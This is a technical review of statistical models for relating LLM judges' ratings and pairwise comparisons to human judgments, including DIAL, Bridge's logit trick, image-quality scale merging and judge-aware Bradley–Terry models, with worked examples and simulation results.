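Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, showing each pair of responses in both orders, on three datasets that also had human choices. Their analysis assigns latent scores to the language models that wrote the responses, rather than to individual responses, so it treats differences in a model's performance from prompt to prompt as noise. The estimated order effects varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first response while others favoured the second.

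To see whether correcting for order matters, the researchers took the five judges whose verdicts changed most often when the responses were swapped. They kept all of these judges' judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the other. A Bradley–Terry model that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human choices, while DIAL's predictions stayed stable. This held even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of its content.

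In a simulation where one item of each pair came first 75% of the time, the typical error in the estimated order effects was 0.039 after 20,000 judgments, compared with 0.68 for models that assumed no order effect. The simulation used the same order effect for every pair, but real order effects may vary between pairs. When the researchers let the effect vary with a standard deviation of 1, the error in each judge's average effect rose to 0.114, but the resulting estimates of human preferences were still better than those from human comparisons alone.

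Removing order effects doesn't make a judge agree with people, so DIAL's second stage uses a small number of human comparisons. The main version requires human latent scores to be a multiple of the judges' consensus scores. In simulations where this relationship held and there were at most 200 human comparisons, the requirement raised Kendall's τ from 0.75 to 0.98. Kendall's τ measures how consistently two rankings order pairs of items, and it equals 1 when the rankings are identical. An adaptive variant lets the human data revise the judges' consensus.

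Cai and colleagues also tested the assumption on Chatbot Arena. For prompts in languages other than English, the test rejected, in every usable split of the data, the hypothesis that human preferences were a multiple of the overall consensus. When they recalculated the consensus from the judges' verdicts on non-English prompts alone, the test did not reject the hypothesis in any split. This suggests that people and judges may share a ranking of chatbots within a language, but that the ranking may differ between languages. The subset has only 828 prompts, though, so the second test may have missed smaller discrepancies.

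DIAL leaves out ties. On Chatbot Arena, the judges declared ties in 6.6% of comparisons, while 30% of the human labels were "tie" or "both bad". If all of these followed Rao and Kupper's model, discarding them would stretch the gaps between human scores by roughly 30% and those between judge scores by roughly 7%. Cai and colleagues reached the same qualitative conclusions when they counted ties as half wins, which is reassuring about the rankings, but the relative spread of human and judge scores remains uncertain.

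### Using one formula for both formats doesn't give one scale

Maia Polo and colleagues' model, Bridge, uses an ordered logit for both absolute ratings and pairwise judgments, but the two formats may not measure the same thing. For pairwise judgments, the latent score can be any function of the prompt and the two responses together, so it need not be the difference between two separate scores. For example, B could have an advantage of 0.8 over A and C an advantage of 0.5 over B, while C scores −0.3 against A. A difference model would require C to score 1.3 against A.

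Bridge also requires only that the cutoffs increase, not that they be symmetric, so they can absorb a constant preference for the first response. Some of its judges chose among five levels of preference, which the analysis merged into three, losing information about the strength of preferences. In the pairwise model, only the covariates take the form of a difference, such as the second response's length minus the first's.

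Bridge still suits its purpose, which is to predict and explain human judgments in whichever format the data use. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model separately to absolute ratings from BiGGen Bench and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Good results on both show that the formula is flexible enough for each format, but they are not evidence that a response has one latent score that governs both kinds of judgment.

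A model that does claim this has to give each response a single score *s* and use it in both formats:

- Comparison: *P*(judgment at or below category *j*) = σ(*c*ⱼ₊₁ − [*s*(B) − *s*(A)])
- Rating: *P*(grade at or below category *k*) = σ(αₖ₊₁ − λ*s*(A))

The comparison must use the difference between the same latent scores that appear in the ratings. Comparisons and ratings need separate cutoffs because the boundary between a tie and "slightly better" is unrelated to the boundary between a 3 and a 4. The factor λ is needed because the noise in a comparison differs from the noise in a single rating, but the ordered logit gives both the same standard deviation.

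The relationship between rating noise and comparison noise depends on how people compare responses. A rater may form a separate impression of each response and pick the higher one. If the errors in the two impressions are independent and equally large, the error in their difference is √2, or 1.41, times as large as the error in either. A gap of 1.13 in the ratings would then appear as 0.8 in the comparisons, and λ would be 1.41. But seeing the responses side by side may produce errors that affect both, such as a misreading of the prompt, and these cancel in the difference. Comparisons are as noisy as ratings if the correlation between the errors is 0.5, and less noisy if it is higher, which puts λ below 1.

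Strictly, logistic ratings and Bradley–Terry comparisons can't both arise from the same independent impressions, because the difference between two logistic errors is not itself logistic. The curves are similar enough that this mismatch rarely matters much. The Bradley–Terry model follows from two independent impressions if their errors have the lopsided Gumbel distribution, one of the extreme-value distributions that Thompson and Singh introduced to the subject in 1967, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023).

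Estimating λ requires responses that raters have judged in both formats. Two responses aren't enough to check the model, because some value of λ will reconcile any two gaps of the same sign. With three responses, each format yields two independent gaps, and the same λ has to fit both. If comparisons put B 0.8 above A and C 0.8 above B, the two rating gaps should also be equal, whether both are 1.13 or both are 0.4. Gaps of 1.13 and 0.4 would fit the model only if the difference arose by chance. More responses make the test stricter.

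Pairwise judgments of responses to the same prompt also can't compare responses across prompts. They could show which of two answers about the aircraft is better, but not whether either is better than an answer about tax law. Only the ratings can place responses to different prompts on one scale, unless the analyst follows DIAL and scores language models instead of individual responses.

### A worked case from image quality

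Image and video quality researchers have combined ratings and pairwise comparisons for longer than language model evaluators have. In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) give each image one latent quality score. The outcome of a comparison depends on the difference between two images' scores plus normal noise. They define the unit so that 75% of people prefer an image that is one unit better, which corresponds to about 1.1 on the log-odds scale.

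Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' raters used a continuous scale, from 0 to 100 in one experiment, so the model has no rating cutoffs. It assumes that a straight line converts ratings into latent quality. Two parameters set the slope and height of the line, and a third gives the noise in a rating relative to the noise in one of the two impressions behind a comparison. An earlier model by Ye and Doermann used rating categories with cutoffs, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues object that it didn't model how the rating and comparison scales were related, so distances on the combined scale couldn't be interpreted as probabilities.

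The straight line fit fairly well. For 60 compressed videos, average ratings and scores estimated from comparisons alone had a correlation of 0.98. For images from TID2013, a large public collection, the correlation had an absolute value of 0.90. A few of the worst images were exceptions and did much worse in the comparisons than in the ratings. The researchers did not think this was enough evidence for a curve, but it is what one would expect if the bottom of the rating scale kept those images from being rated any lower.

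The relative noise varied a great deal between tasks. The table below also converts it into λ, by dividing 1.41 by the noise ratio.

| Task | Noise ratio, rating to comparison | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Video compression | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| Image quality, TID2013 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Image quality, LIVE | 0.80 | 1.77 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 1.74 | 0.81 |
| Distances between cities | 0.91 | 1.55 |
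| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| People's ages from photographs | 0.76 | 1.86 |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues caution that the ratios for the last four tasks partly reflect the number of judgments of each kind. Even so, the ratios for the two collections of still images fall on opposite sides of 1, although the task was nearly the same. A scale factor estimated in one study can't safely be reused in another, and the researchers recommend measuring it in a pilot study.

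The last four tasks have correct answers, so they can show whether combining the formats improves accuracy. For distances between cities, the typical error was 0.26 with ratings, 0.30 with comparisons and 0.19 with both. For piano notes, comparisons alone did slightly better than the combination (0.32 against 0.33), because the ratings were so much worse (0.60). For spelling mistakes, ratings alone were best. Combining the formats helps when both are reasonably accurate, but adding a poor format to a good one can reduce accuracy. For ages, the comparisons fell into unconnected groups and couldn't produce a scale on their own, but adding them to the ratings still reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.39.

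The same method can join separate datasets. The researchers merged TID2013 with LIVE, another image collection, by asking people to compare 158 pairs, each with one image from TID2013 and one from LIVE. The distances between images on the merged scale had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how often people preferred one image to the other. Those comparisons had also helped to build the scale, so the correlation shows that the model can represent them but doesn't test whether it can predict new ones. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later realigned several existing datasets into one of more than 4,000 images (*Consolidated Dataset and Metrics*, 2020).

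Ratings and pairwise comparisons can correlate well overall even when different content is on different scales. *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons* reports a video quality experiment in which average ratings had a strong linear relationship with scores from comparisons, but the line differed from one piece of content to another. Comparing clips of different content improved the relationship. For language models, the equivalent would be comparing answers to different prompts, which evaluators seldom ask judges to do.

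A study can build a single scale without testing whether one exists. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of images that record the direction of light, people first rated each image in one of four categories. They then compared only the pairs that the ratings had left ambiguous, and these comparisons refined the order within categories without changing the order between them. This method efficiently produces detailed scores, but the comparisons could never contradict the ratings, so the two formats would have produced a common scale even if they measured different things.

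The straight line in the image-quality model suits LLM judges less well because they tend to use only a few of the available numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to human comparisons of the same texts. The scores from the human comparisons were spread along a continuum, but Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the 935 campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Ratings from different models also clustered around different numbers.

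A judge's ratings can bunch at one grade, such as 8, and still fit a shared scale, because the cutoffs on either side of that grade can be far apart. A straight line would instead treat all the texts that got an 8 as nearly equal. The cutoffs can't distinguish between texts with the same most likely grade, so an analyst also needs the probabilities the judge assigns to the other grades. Licht and colleagues found that the probability-weighted average of the grades measured the texts better than either the most likely grade or the judge's pairwise judgments.

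## Linking the judge's score to the human score

Bridge takes the probability that a judge assigns to each grade, including the grades it doesn't output, and converts these probabilities into a latent score for each response. It then relates that score to human ratings of the same response. Maia Polo and colleagues presented the method in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### The model

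The *human score* Zʰ is the latent score behind people's ratings of a response, and the *judge score* Zˡ is the one behind the judge's. Each has its own ordered logit:

*P*(human rating ≤ *k*) = σ(αₖ₊₁ − Zʰ)

*P*(judge rating ≤ *k*) = σ(ηₖ₊₁ − Zˡ)

People have cutoffs α and the judge has cutoffs η. A single equation links the two scores:

Zˡ = βZʰ + γᵀX.

X is a list of *covariates*, measured features of the response such as its word count, its number of bold words or a language model's rating of its creativity. Each covariate has a coefficient in γ, and γᵀX is the sum of each covariate times its coefficient. A positive coefficient for length means that the judge favours long responses more than people do. If the judge and people favour long responses equally, the coefficient is zero because the human score already includes the effect of length.

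The coefficient β scales the human score. With β = 2, a response one unit better on the human scale is two units better on the judge's. But the ordered logit gives human and judge noise the same standard deviation, so β also depends on how consistent the ratings are. Human noise usually includes disagreement between different people, while the judge's noise is only the variation in one language model's output. So β can be above 1 even if the judge doesn't exaggerate differences.

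β also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. For a judge that answers with a single word, yes or no, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of its answer. This doubles both β and γ, although the language model is the same. An analyst who wants to compare the length bias of two judges should therefore divide γ by β, which expresses the bias in units of the human score.

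The link has no constant term, because the human cutoffs would absorb it. In Bridge, the cutoffs therefore account for any constant difference, such as Judge 1's lower grades for all ten aircraft responses. To estimate a penalty that affects only some responses, such as those that don't name Abraham Wald, an analyst can add a covariate for the missing name.

### The logit trick

Neither latent score is observable, but the judge's is easier to recover because an analyst can find out how likely the judge was to give each grade. Maia Polo and colleagues use this in a three-step procedure that they call the *logit trick*:

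1. For each response, obtain the judge's probability for every category.
2. Find the judge scores and judge cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. Fit an ordered logit to the human ratings, with (Zˡ − γᵀX)/β in place of the human score.

To see how the second step works, suppose a judge's probabilities for two responses follow an ordered logit exactly:

| | 1 | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
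|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response: probability | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Better response: log-odds | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Worse response: probability | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Worse response: log-odds | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Each log-odds value is a cutoff minus the judge score, so the steps along a row (1.5, 1.0 and 1.5) are the gaps between neighbouring cutoffs. The log-odds for the two responses differ by 2 in every column, so their judge scores differ by 2. Setting the lowest cutoff to 0 gives cutoffs of 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and judge scores of 3 and 1.

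Real judges don't follow the model exactly, so the second step minimises the total absolute difference between the model's probabilities and the judge's. With 100 responses and five grades, there are 400 independent probabilities but only 103 unknowns (100 scores and three cutoffs), so the model could fit badly. Maia Polo and colleagues report an average discrepancy below 0.04 for every judge. On a five-grade scale, a discrepancy of 0.04 by their measure means the model puts about 8% of the judge's probability on the wrong grades.

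A good fit to the judge's grade probabilities is weaker support for the ordered logit than it seems. If a judge puts nearly all its probability on one grade, the model can reproduce that by placing the score between two widely spaced cutoffs. It would therefore also fit a judge that worked through a checklist and always gave a confident grade. The fit is more informative when the judge spreads its probability over several grades, because the ordered logit can reproduce only some of those distributions.

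A shortcut for the second step is to use the negative log-odds of the lowest grade as the judge score. In the table, this gives the correct scores of 3 and 1. But good responses rarely get the lowest grade, and a fall in its probability from 0.002 to 0.001 would raise the score by 0.69 even if the other probabilities barely changed. The full method is less sensitive to such small changes because it uses all the grades.

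The third step is an ordinary regression that predicts the human rating from the judge score and the covariates. Software fits it by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the parameter values that make the observed human ratings most probable. The coefficient of the judge score is 1/β and the coefficients of the covariates are −γ/β. If the judge's scores are unrelated to human ratings, 1/β is close to zero, so a very large β is a sign of an uninformative judge, even though the equation seems to describe one that responds strongly to human preferences.

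When human ratings are scarce, an analyst can leave out the covariates. A five-grade model then has only four human cutoffs and β to estimate in the third step. This version can correct the judge's probabilities, but changing its ranking of the responses requires covariates, because without them a higher judge score always gives a higher predicted human score if β is positive.

Maia Polo and colleagues also describe two variants. One is for scales with many values, such as 0 to 100, and models the average rating instead of the probability of each grade. The other ignores the order of the categories and gives every category except one its own latent score. With five grades, there are four links between the human and judge latent scores, so this variant no longer places responses on a single scale.

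### A worked example

Suppose a judge and a person each decide whether a response is acceptable. With two categories, the judge has one cutoff, which is 0 by convention. The judge's score is then the log-odds of a yes. If the judge says yes with probability 0.9, its score is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

Let β be 2, the coefficient for length 0.5 and the human cutoff 0.3. The response is one standard deviation longer than average, so X is 1. The predicted human score is

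Zʰ = (2.20 − 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.85,

and the predicted probability that a person says yes is σ(0.85 − 0.3), or 0.63. Dividing by β accounts for most of the correction, since it alone would reduce the probability from 0.90 to 0.75. The human cutoff reduces it further to 0.69, and the correction for length to 0.63.

The last reduction compares two responses that have the same judge score but different lengths. It doesn't mean that making a response longer would make people like it less. In this model, adding length without changing the human score would raise the judge score by 0.5, and the correction would remove that increase.

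With two categories and no covariates, Bridge is the same as *Platt scaling*, a method from 1999 that fits a logistic regression to a classifier's scores to make its probabilities more accurate. *OSCAR* (2026) applies a similar link to scores for language models instead of single responses. It estimates each model's score from judges' comparisons, then predicts human votes from the difference between two models' scores, using an intercept and a slope. The slope has the same role as 1/β.

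### Where the judge's probabilities come from

A language model writes text in short pieces called *tokens* and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the judge has to answer immediately with a grade, the analyst can read off the probability of each grade. Several tokens may stand for the same answer, such as "yes" with and without a capital letter, so the analyst adds up their probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for yes-or-no verdicts and divides the total for yes by the combined total for yes and no. According to the paper, recording only the sampled verdict discards most of the information about how items rank.

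Token probabilities take little compute to obtain and have no sampling error, but companies don't always reveal all of them. *Auditing the Judge* examines a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so a grade outside the top 20 appears to have zero probability.

Token probabilities are also hard to use when the judge reasons before it answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) notes that probabilities read from the input alone may not match what a model outputs after reasoning. Probabilities read after the reasoning depend on which line of argument the judge produced in that attempt. Suppose that in 70% of attempts its reasoning concludes that the aircraft response is correct, and it then says yes with probability 0.99. In the other 30% its reasoning concludes that the response contains an error, and it says yes with probability 0.05. The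 overall probability of a yes is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.71, but an analyst who read the probability after a single attempt would get either 0.99 or 0.05.

Maia Polo and colleagues therefore asked each reasoning judge to rate every response 50 times and counted how often it gave each grade. They kept only items for which every judge produced at least 25 valid ratings. In their main experiments, they used this method for three open judges. They used token probabilities for three GPT models because repeated reasoning would have cost too much. Differences in β or γ between the open judges and the GPT models could partly reflect this difference in method.

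Some evidence suggests that reasoning narrows a judge's distribution of grades. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares judges with and without reasoning and attributes the narrowing to "sharpening", in which a judge loses its initial uncertainty by committing to one line of reasoning. For absolute ratings, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons when the mean of the distribution was used as the score, but reasoning usually helped with direct choices between two responses. The mean also did better than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons, which supports Bridge's use of the whole distribution.

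However, the researchers measured the distribution after a single line of reasoning, which the judge produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. In the example above, this method would make the judge look nearly certain even though repeated attempts give different answers. The result is a good reason not to read probabilities after one attempt, but it doesn't show that the spread of grades from 50 separate attempts would be too narrow.

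With 50 attempts, the judge may give the same answer every time, which would make its estimated log-odds infinite. Maia Polo and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.01 to the probability of each category and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. For a yes-or-no judgment, this has the following effect:

| Yes answers out of 50 | 45 | 48 | 49 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score without smoothing | 2.20 | 3.18 | 3.89 | infinite |
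| Judge score with smoothing | 2.11 | 2.97 | 3.50 | 4.62 |

Smoothing hardly affects moderate scores, but the highest possible score depends on the arbitrary constant added. Adding 0.001 instead of 0.01 would raise it from 4.62 to 6.91. The researchers also smooth token probabilities, although these are rarely exactly zero. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are 4.6 apart in log-odds before smoothing and only 0.1 apart afterwards. This is harmless if such differences in confidence are meaningless, but otherwise it makes the judge's highest-scoring responses look more alike than they are.

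### How precise the estimates are

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct and there are many human ratings, the estimates of β, γ and the human cutoffs are approximately normally distributed around the true values. An analyst can therefore calculate confidence intervals and test whether each covariate's coefficient is zero. When testing many covariates at once, the researchers use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results.

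When the judge's probabilities come from repeated sampling, the theorem also requires the number of judge samples per response, *m*, to grow faster than the number of responses with human ratings, *n*, so that *n*/*m* approaches zero as *n* grows.

The experiments were far from this condition. The BiGGen Bench data had about 2,780 responses and the Chatbot Arena data about 5,000 comparisons, before the researchers removed items with too few valid ratings. With 50 samples per item, *n*/*m* was about 56 for BiGGen Bench and 100 for Chatbot Arena. Even making *m* equal to *n* on BiGGen Bench would have required more than 7.7 million ratings from each judge.

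An extended version of the theorem covers the case where *n*/*m* approaches a constant instead of zero, adding a variance term for the error in the estimated judge scores. But the researchers' formula for standard errors treats the judge scores as known. It uses only the *observed Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the best estimates. The standard errors therefore leave out a source of uncertainty for the judges that used repeated sampling, but not for the GPT models.

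The missing variance is probably smaller than a ratio of 56 suggests, because the sampling errors for different responses are largely independent and tend to average out. Bias is a more serious concern, because random error in a predictor weakens its estimated relationship with the outcome, and collecting more responses doesn't correct this.

For example, suppose β is 2, the true judge scores have a standard deviation of 2, and sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 samples and a 0.9 probability of a yes, the error is about this large (0.47). The estimate of β will be about 2.1 on average. With 200 yes-or-no human ratings, the standard error of β is about 0.4, so the bias hardly matters. With 5,000 ratings, the standard error is about 0.08, which is smaller than the bias. So *m* needs to increase with *n*, and 50 samples may be enough for a small study but not for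 a large one.

### A link with no residual

Most regression models include a *residual*, the part of the outcome that the predictors don't explain. Bridge includes random noise in each rating, but no residual in the link between the two latent scores. Once β and γ are known, the judge score and the covariates determine the human score exactly, so two responses with the same judge probabilities and covariates get the same human score.

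Bridge makes the strong assumption that people and the judge share a latent score. Suppose that the judge's probability of answering yes is 0.9 for two aircraft responses of the same length. One is correct, and 95% of people accept it. The other makes a subtle error that the judge misses, and 31% of people accept it. Bridge would predict 63% for both. If such pairs were common, its predictions would be well calibrated, because people would accept 63% of these responses on average, but they would be wrong for every response. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that people and the judge share a latent score.

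Several human ratings of each response would reveal the problem. If Bridge's model is correct, two people's ratings of the same response are independent given the judge score and covariates, so both people would accept a response with probability 0.63², or 40%. If half the responses are correct and half contain the subtle error, both people accept 50% of the time. With only one human rating per response, the analyst can't tell these two situations apart, because the differences between responses add to the apparent noise in human ratings.

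The missing residual can also distort the coefficients. Suppose the judge has opinions of its own, so that the true link is

Zˡ = βZʰ + γᵀX + *u*,

where *u* is unrelated to both the human score and the covariates. If β is 1 and *u* varies as much as the human score does, fitting Bridge gives a β slightly above 2. The analyst might conclude that the judge exaggerates the differences between responses, when in fact it perceives them correctly but adds differences of its own.

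The effect on γ can be more misleading. Suppose each extra unit of length raises the human score by 0.5, the judge values length exactly as people do, and *u* varies as much as the part of the human score unrelated to length. The true γ is 0, but Bridge will estimate about −0.5. The judge score predicts the human score imperfectly, so length helps to predict it too. Among responses with the same judge score, people tend to prefer the longer ones, and Bridge can represent this only as the judge undervaluing length.

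This matters for interpreting Bridge's benchmark results, in which the length coefficient was negative for every judge. Maia Polo and colleagues name misspecification, including omitted covariates, as the method's main limitation, and they describe the coefficients as associations rather than causal effects. But adding covariates would solve the problem only if they captured whatever makes the judge's preferences differ from human preferences.

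Other models allow for unmeasured differences. In *CARE* (2026), each judge's ratings can follow an ordered logit that depends on several hidden factors, some of which may be confounders, such as a preference for a certain style. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to people and to LLM judges, so each summary has two latent scores that don't have to match.

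### Two other links

Bridge compares one judge with people as a group. Two other approaches make different choices about cutoffs, discrimination and the role of human ratings:

| | Bridge | Grader-effect model | Judge-aware Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Either | Either | Pairwise judgments without ties |
| Cutoffs | Separate for people and the judge | Shared | Fixed at zero |
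| Constant difference in severity | In the cutoffs | In the grader's coefficient | Cancels out |
| Avoidance of extreme grades | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Discrimination | Differs through β | Same for every grader | Separate for each judge |
| Effect of length | Yes | With an added term | No |
| Human judgments | Required | Treated as another grader's | Not used |

Dubois and colleagues developed the grader-effect model at the UK AI Security Institute. For absolute ratings, its simplest version gives each rating a latent score of *b*₀ + *b*₁*G*, where *G* is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person. The judge's latent score minus the person's is therefore 2*b*₁, so if *b*₁ is −0.5, the judge's score is 1 lower. The analysis is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution for *b*₁ instead of a single estimate. Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking whether the grader term improves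 predictions compared with a model without it.

This model is easier to use than Bridge because it needs only the ratings, not the judge's probabilities. But its shared cutoffs can't represent a judge that avoids extreme grades, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges avoided them.

Dubois and colleagues extend the basic model with terms for other questions, such as whether a judge favours its own responses. To test this, an analyst adds an *interaction* between the grader and the language model that wrote the response, which lets the gap between two language models differ between graders. A difference in the gap doesn't necessarily show favouritism, though. If a person places language model A one unit above B, and the judge places it two units above, the judge may favour A or may have higher discrimination. Comparing more language models helps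 to separate these explanations, because higher discrimination would stretch all the gaps by the same factor.

Dubois and colleagues add response length as a predictor to test for a preference for longer responses, but its coefficient could be positive because longer responses are better. An interaction between grader and length would show whether the judge rewards length more than people do. In Bridge, γ measures this difference.

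When there are several people and several judges, a *hierarchical* model gives each grader a separate severity, which varies around one average for people and another for judges. Estimates for graders with few ratings move towards their group's average, which makes them less erratic. The model can show whether a judge is unusually severe or falls within the range of individual people. Bridge can't make that comparison because it has only one set of human cutoffs.

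The most flexible version has an interaction between grader and item, so each grader can have a different opinion of each response. This provides the residual that Bridge lacks. However, if each grader rates each response only once, the data do little to separate real differences of opinion from noise, and the results will depend heavily on the prior. Repeated ratings would help, but while they are easy to collect from a judge, they are much harder to get from people.

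The judge-aware model addresses a different problem, which is how to combine many judges when there are no human ratings. In the model of Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, judge *k* prefers language model *i* to language model *j* with probability

σ(*a*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the latent scores of the language models and *a*ₖ is the judge's discrimination. For a gap of 0.8, a judge with a discrimination of 2 picks the better model 83% of the time, while a judge with a discrimination of 0.5 does so 60% of the time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same idea for absolute ratings, with a different amount of noise for each variant of a judge.

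Pooling the two judges in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model distorts the scale. With equal numbers of judgments from each judge, the better model wins 72% of comparisons when the gap between the two models is 0.8 and 88% when it is 2.4. The corresponding log-odds are 0.92 and 1.99, so a gap three times as large appears only 2.2 times as large. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimates more precise without correcting this distortion, which is why Xu and colleagues warn that extra data can make rankings "more confidently wrong".

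Doubling every latent score and halving every discrimination leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores and discriminations are identifiable only relative to each other. Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the scores to sum to zero and the logarithms of the discriminations to do the same. They prove that the estimates are then unique if at least two language models differ in quality, and that they become approximately normal as the number of comparisons grows. They also require every discrimination to be positive, because reversing the sign of all the scores and discriminations would otherwise give the same probabilities. The model can therefore represent a judge that chooses almost at random, but not one that consistently prefers worse responses.

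Xu and colleagues stress that discrimination measures how strongly a judge responds to the ranking the model has learned, not whether the judge is correct. An analyst could include people as one more rater, and the judge's discrimination divided by theirs would then have the same role as β. But if most of the judgments came from judges that shared a bias, the latent scores would largely reflect that bias, and people who disagreed with it would appear to have low discrimination.

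## Tests on simulated data

With real ratings, researchers don't know the true values of β and γ, so they can't check their estimates against them. In a simulation, they choose the true values, generate ratings from them and check whether the method recovers those values. A common version is the *parameter recovery* study. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) reports one for language models that grade short answers. It fits a model to real grading decisions, generates new decisions from the fitted model, refits the model to those and compares the two sets of estimates.

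A close match between the recovered and original values means that the data contain enough information to estimate the parameters if the model is right, but it isn't evidence that the model is right, because the decisions were generated from that model. The study also rescales the recovered values to the original mean and standard deviation before measuring the error. This is reasonable when the unit is arbitrary, but it would hide the error if a method doubled every estimate.

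Simulations can show whether a method would find a link between human and LLM judge ratings if it existed, and how wrong the method would be if the link had a different form from the one it assumes. They can't show that real people and LLM judges share a scale, because the researcher decides whether the simulated ones do.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on real responses from BiGGen Bench with planted biases. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" ratings and also acted as the judge. In the first test, the researchers subtracted the covariate for one formatting feature directly from the judge score, which lowers that feature's true coefficient by 1. The estimates were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

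| Planted bias | Bold or italics | Headers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 (0.21) | −0.36 (0.35) | −0.17 (0.16) |
| Against bold or italics | −1.26 (0.21) | −0.36 (0.35) | −0.17 (0.16) |
| Against headers | −0.26 (0.21) | −1.36 (0.35) | −0.17 (0.16) |
| Against lists | −0.26 (0.21) | −0.36 (0.35) | −1.17 (0.16) |

Each targeted estimate moves by exactly −1 and nothing else changes, including the standard errors. Algebra guarantees this. The last step of the logit trick predicts the human ratings from (Zˡ − γᵀX)/β. If X₁ is the covariate for bold or italics, subtracting it from the judge score gives

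(Zˡ − X₁ − γ₁X₁ − γ₂X₂ − γ₃X₃)/β = (Zˡ − (γ₁ + 1)X₁ − γ₂X₂ − γ₃X₃)/β.

The right-hand side is the original expression with γ₁ + 1 in place of γ₁. Any value of γ₁ therefore fits the altered scores exactly as well as γ₁ + 1 fitted the original ones. If the best value was −0.26, it is now −1.26, and the likelihood has the same shape around it, so the standard error is unchanged. This argument doesn't depend on the human ratings, so the estimate would have moved by −1 even if they had been random.

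The test confirms that the code's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't measure Bridge's power to detect bias. Only the first row is informative. With the same language model in both roles, the true coefficients should be close to zero, and all three estimates are within 1.3 standard errors of zero. The standard errors imply that, at the usual 5% significance level, Bridge would miss a bias of 0.3 against lists or 0.7 against headers about half the time.

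Maia Polo and colleagues got more direct evidence about statistical power by refitting Bridge to random fractions of the real human-labelled data. With half of the BiGGen Bench data, Bridge recovered 60% of the coefficients that were significant in the full data, and with a tenth it recovered 14%. For Chatbot Arena, the figures were 46% and 8%. The full-data results may themselves be wrong, but researchers with a small sample clearly can't conclude that a judge is unbiased just because Bridge found no significant coefficients.

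In the second test, the researchers planted the bias by telling the judge to give lower scores to responses with a particular feature. The outcome was no longer guaranteed:

| Instruction | Bold or italics | Headers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 (0.21) | −0.36 (0.35) | −0.17 (0.16) |
| Penalise bold or italics | −1.99 (0.29) | 0.47 (0.49) | −1.58 (0.23) |
| Penalise headers | −0.07 (0.43) | −1.01 (0.71) | −3.06 (0.35) |
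| Penalise lists | −0.17 (0.32) | −0.23 (0.54) | −5.66 (0.26) |

The instruction about lists had the intended effect. But after the instruction about headers, the estimate for headers was not significantly different from zero, and the estimate for lists was three times as large. An analyst who didn't know about the instruction would have concluded that the judge was biased against lists.

Maia Polo and colleagues explain that the judge tends to be biased against lists throughout, but the estimate for lists in the first row is close to zero. The judge may have responded to an instruction about headers by penalising formatting in general, in which case Bridge's estimates of its behaviour are correct. Alternatively, headers and lists may usually appear together, so Bridge had few responses from which to separate their effects. The researchers could find out by deleting only the headers from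 some responses and having the judge rate them again.

They also conclude that Bridge recovers the magnitude of planted biases. The second test can't support this, because an instruction has no numerical size to compare with the estimate. The instructions probably changed β as well. Because γ is in the judge's units, doubling β would double the standard errors, and all three in the headers row are about twice those in the first row. Estimates may therefore not be comparable across rows, though they are within a row.

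### Distorting the link

A third test asks what happens when the link isn't a straight line. Maia Polo and colleagues simulated human scores and three covariates from independent standard normal distributions. They set β and all three γ coefficients to 1 and generated judge scores from

Zˡ = βZʰ + γᵀX + δ(γᵀX)².

They then fitted Bridge without the squared term. The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate:

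| Estimate | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.266 | 0.960 | 24.958 |
| γ | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.345 |
| Human score | 0.014 | 0.072 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.563 | 0.789 |
| Probability of each grade | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.117 |

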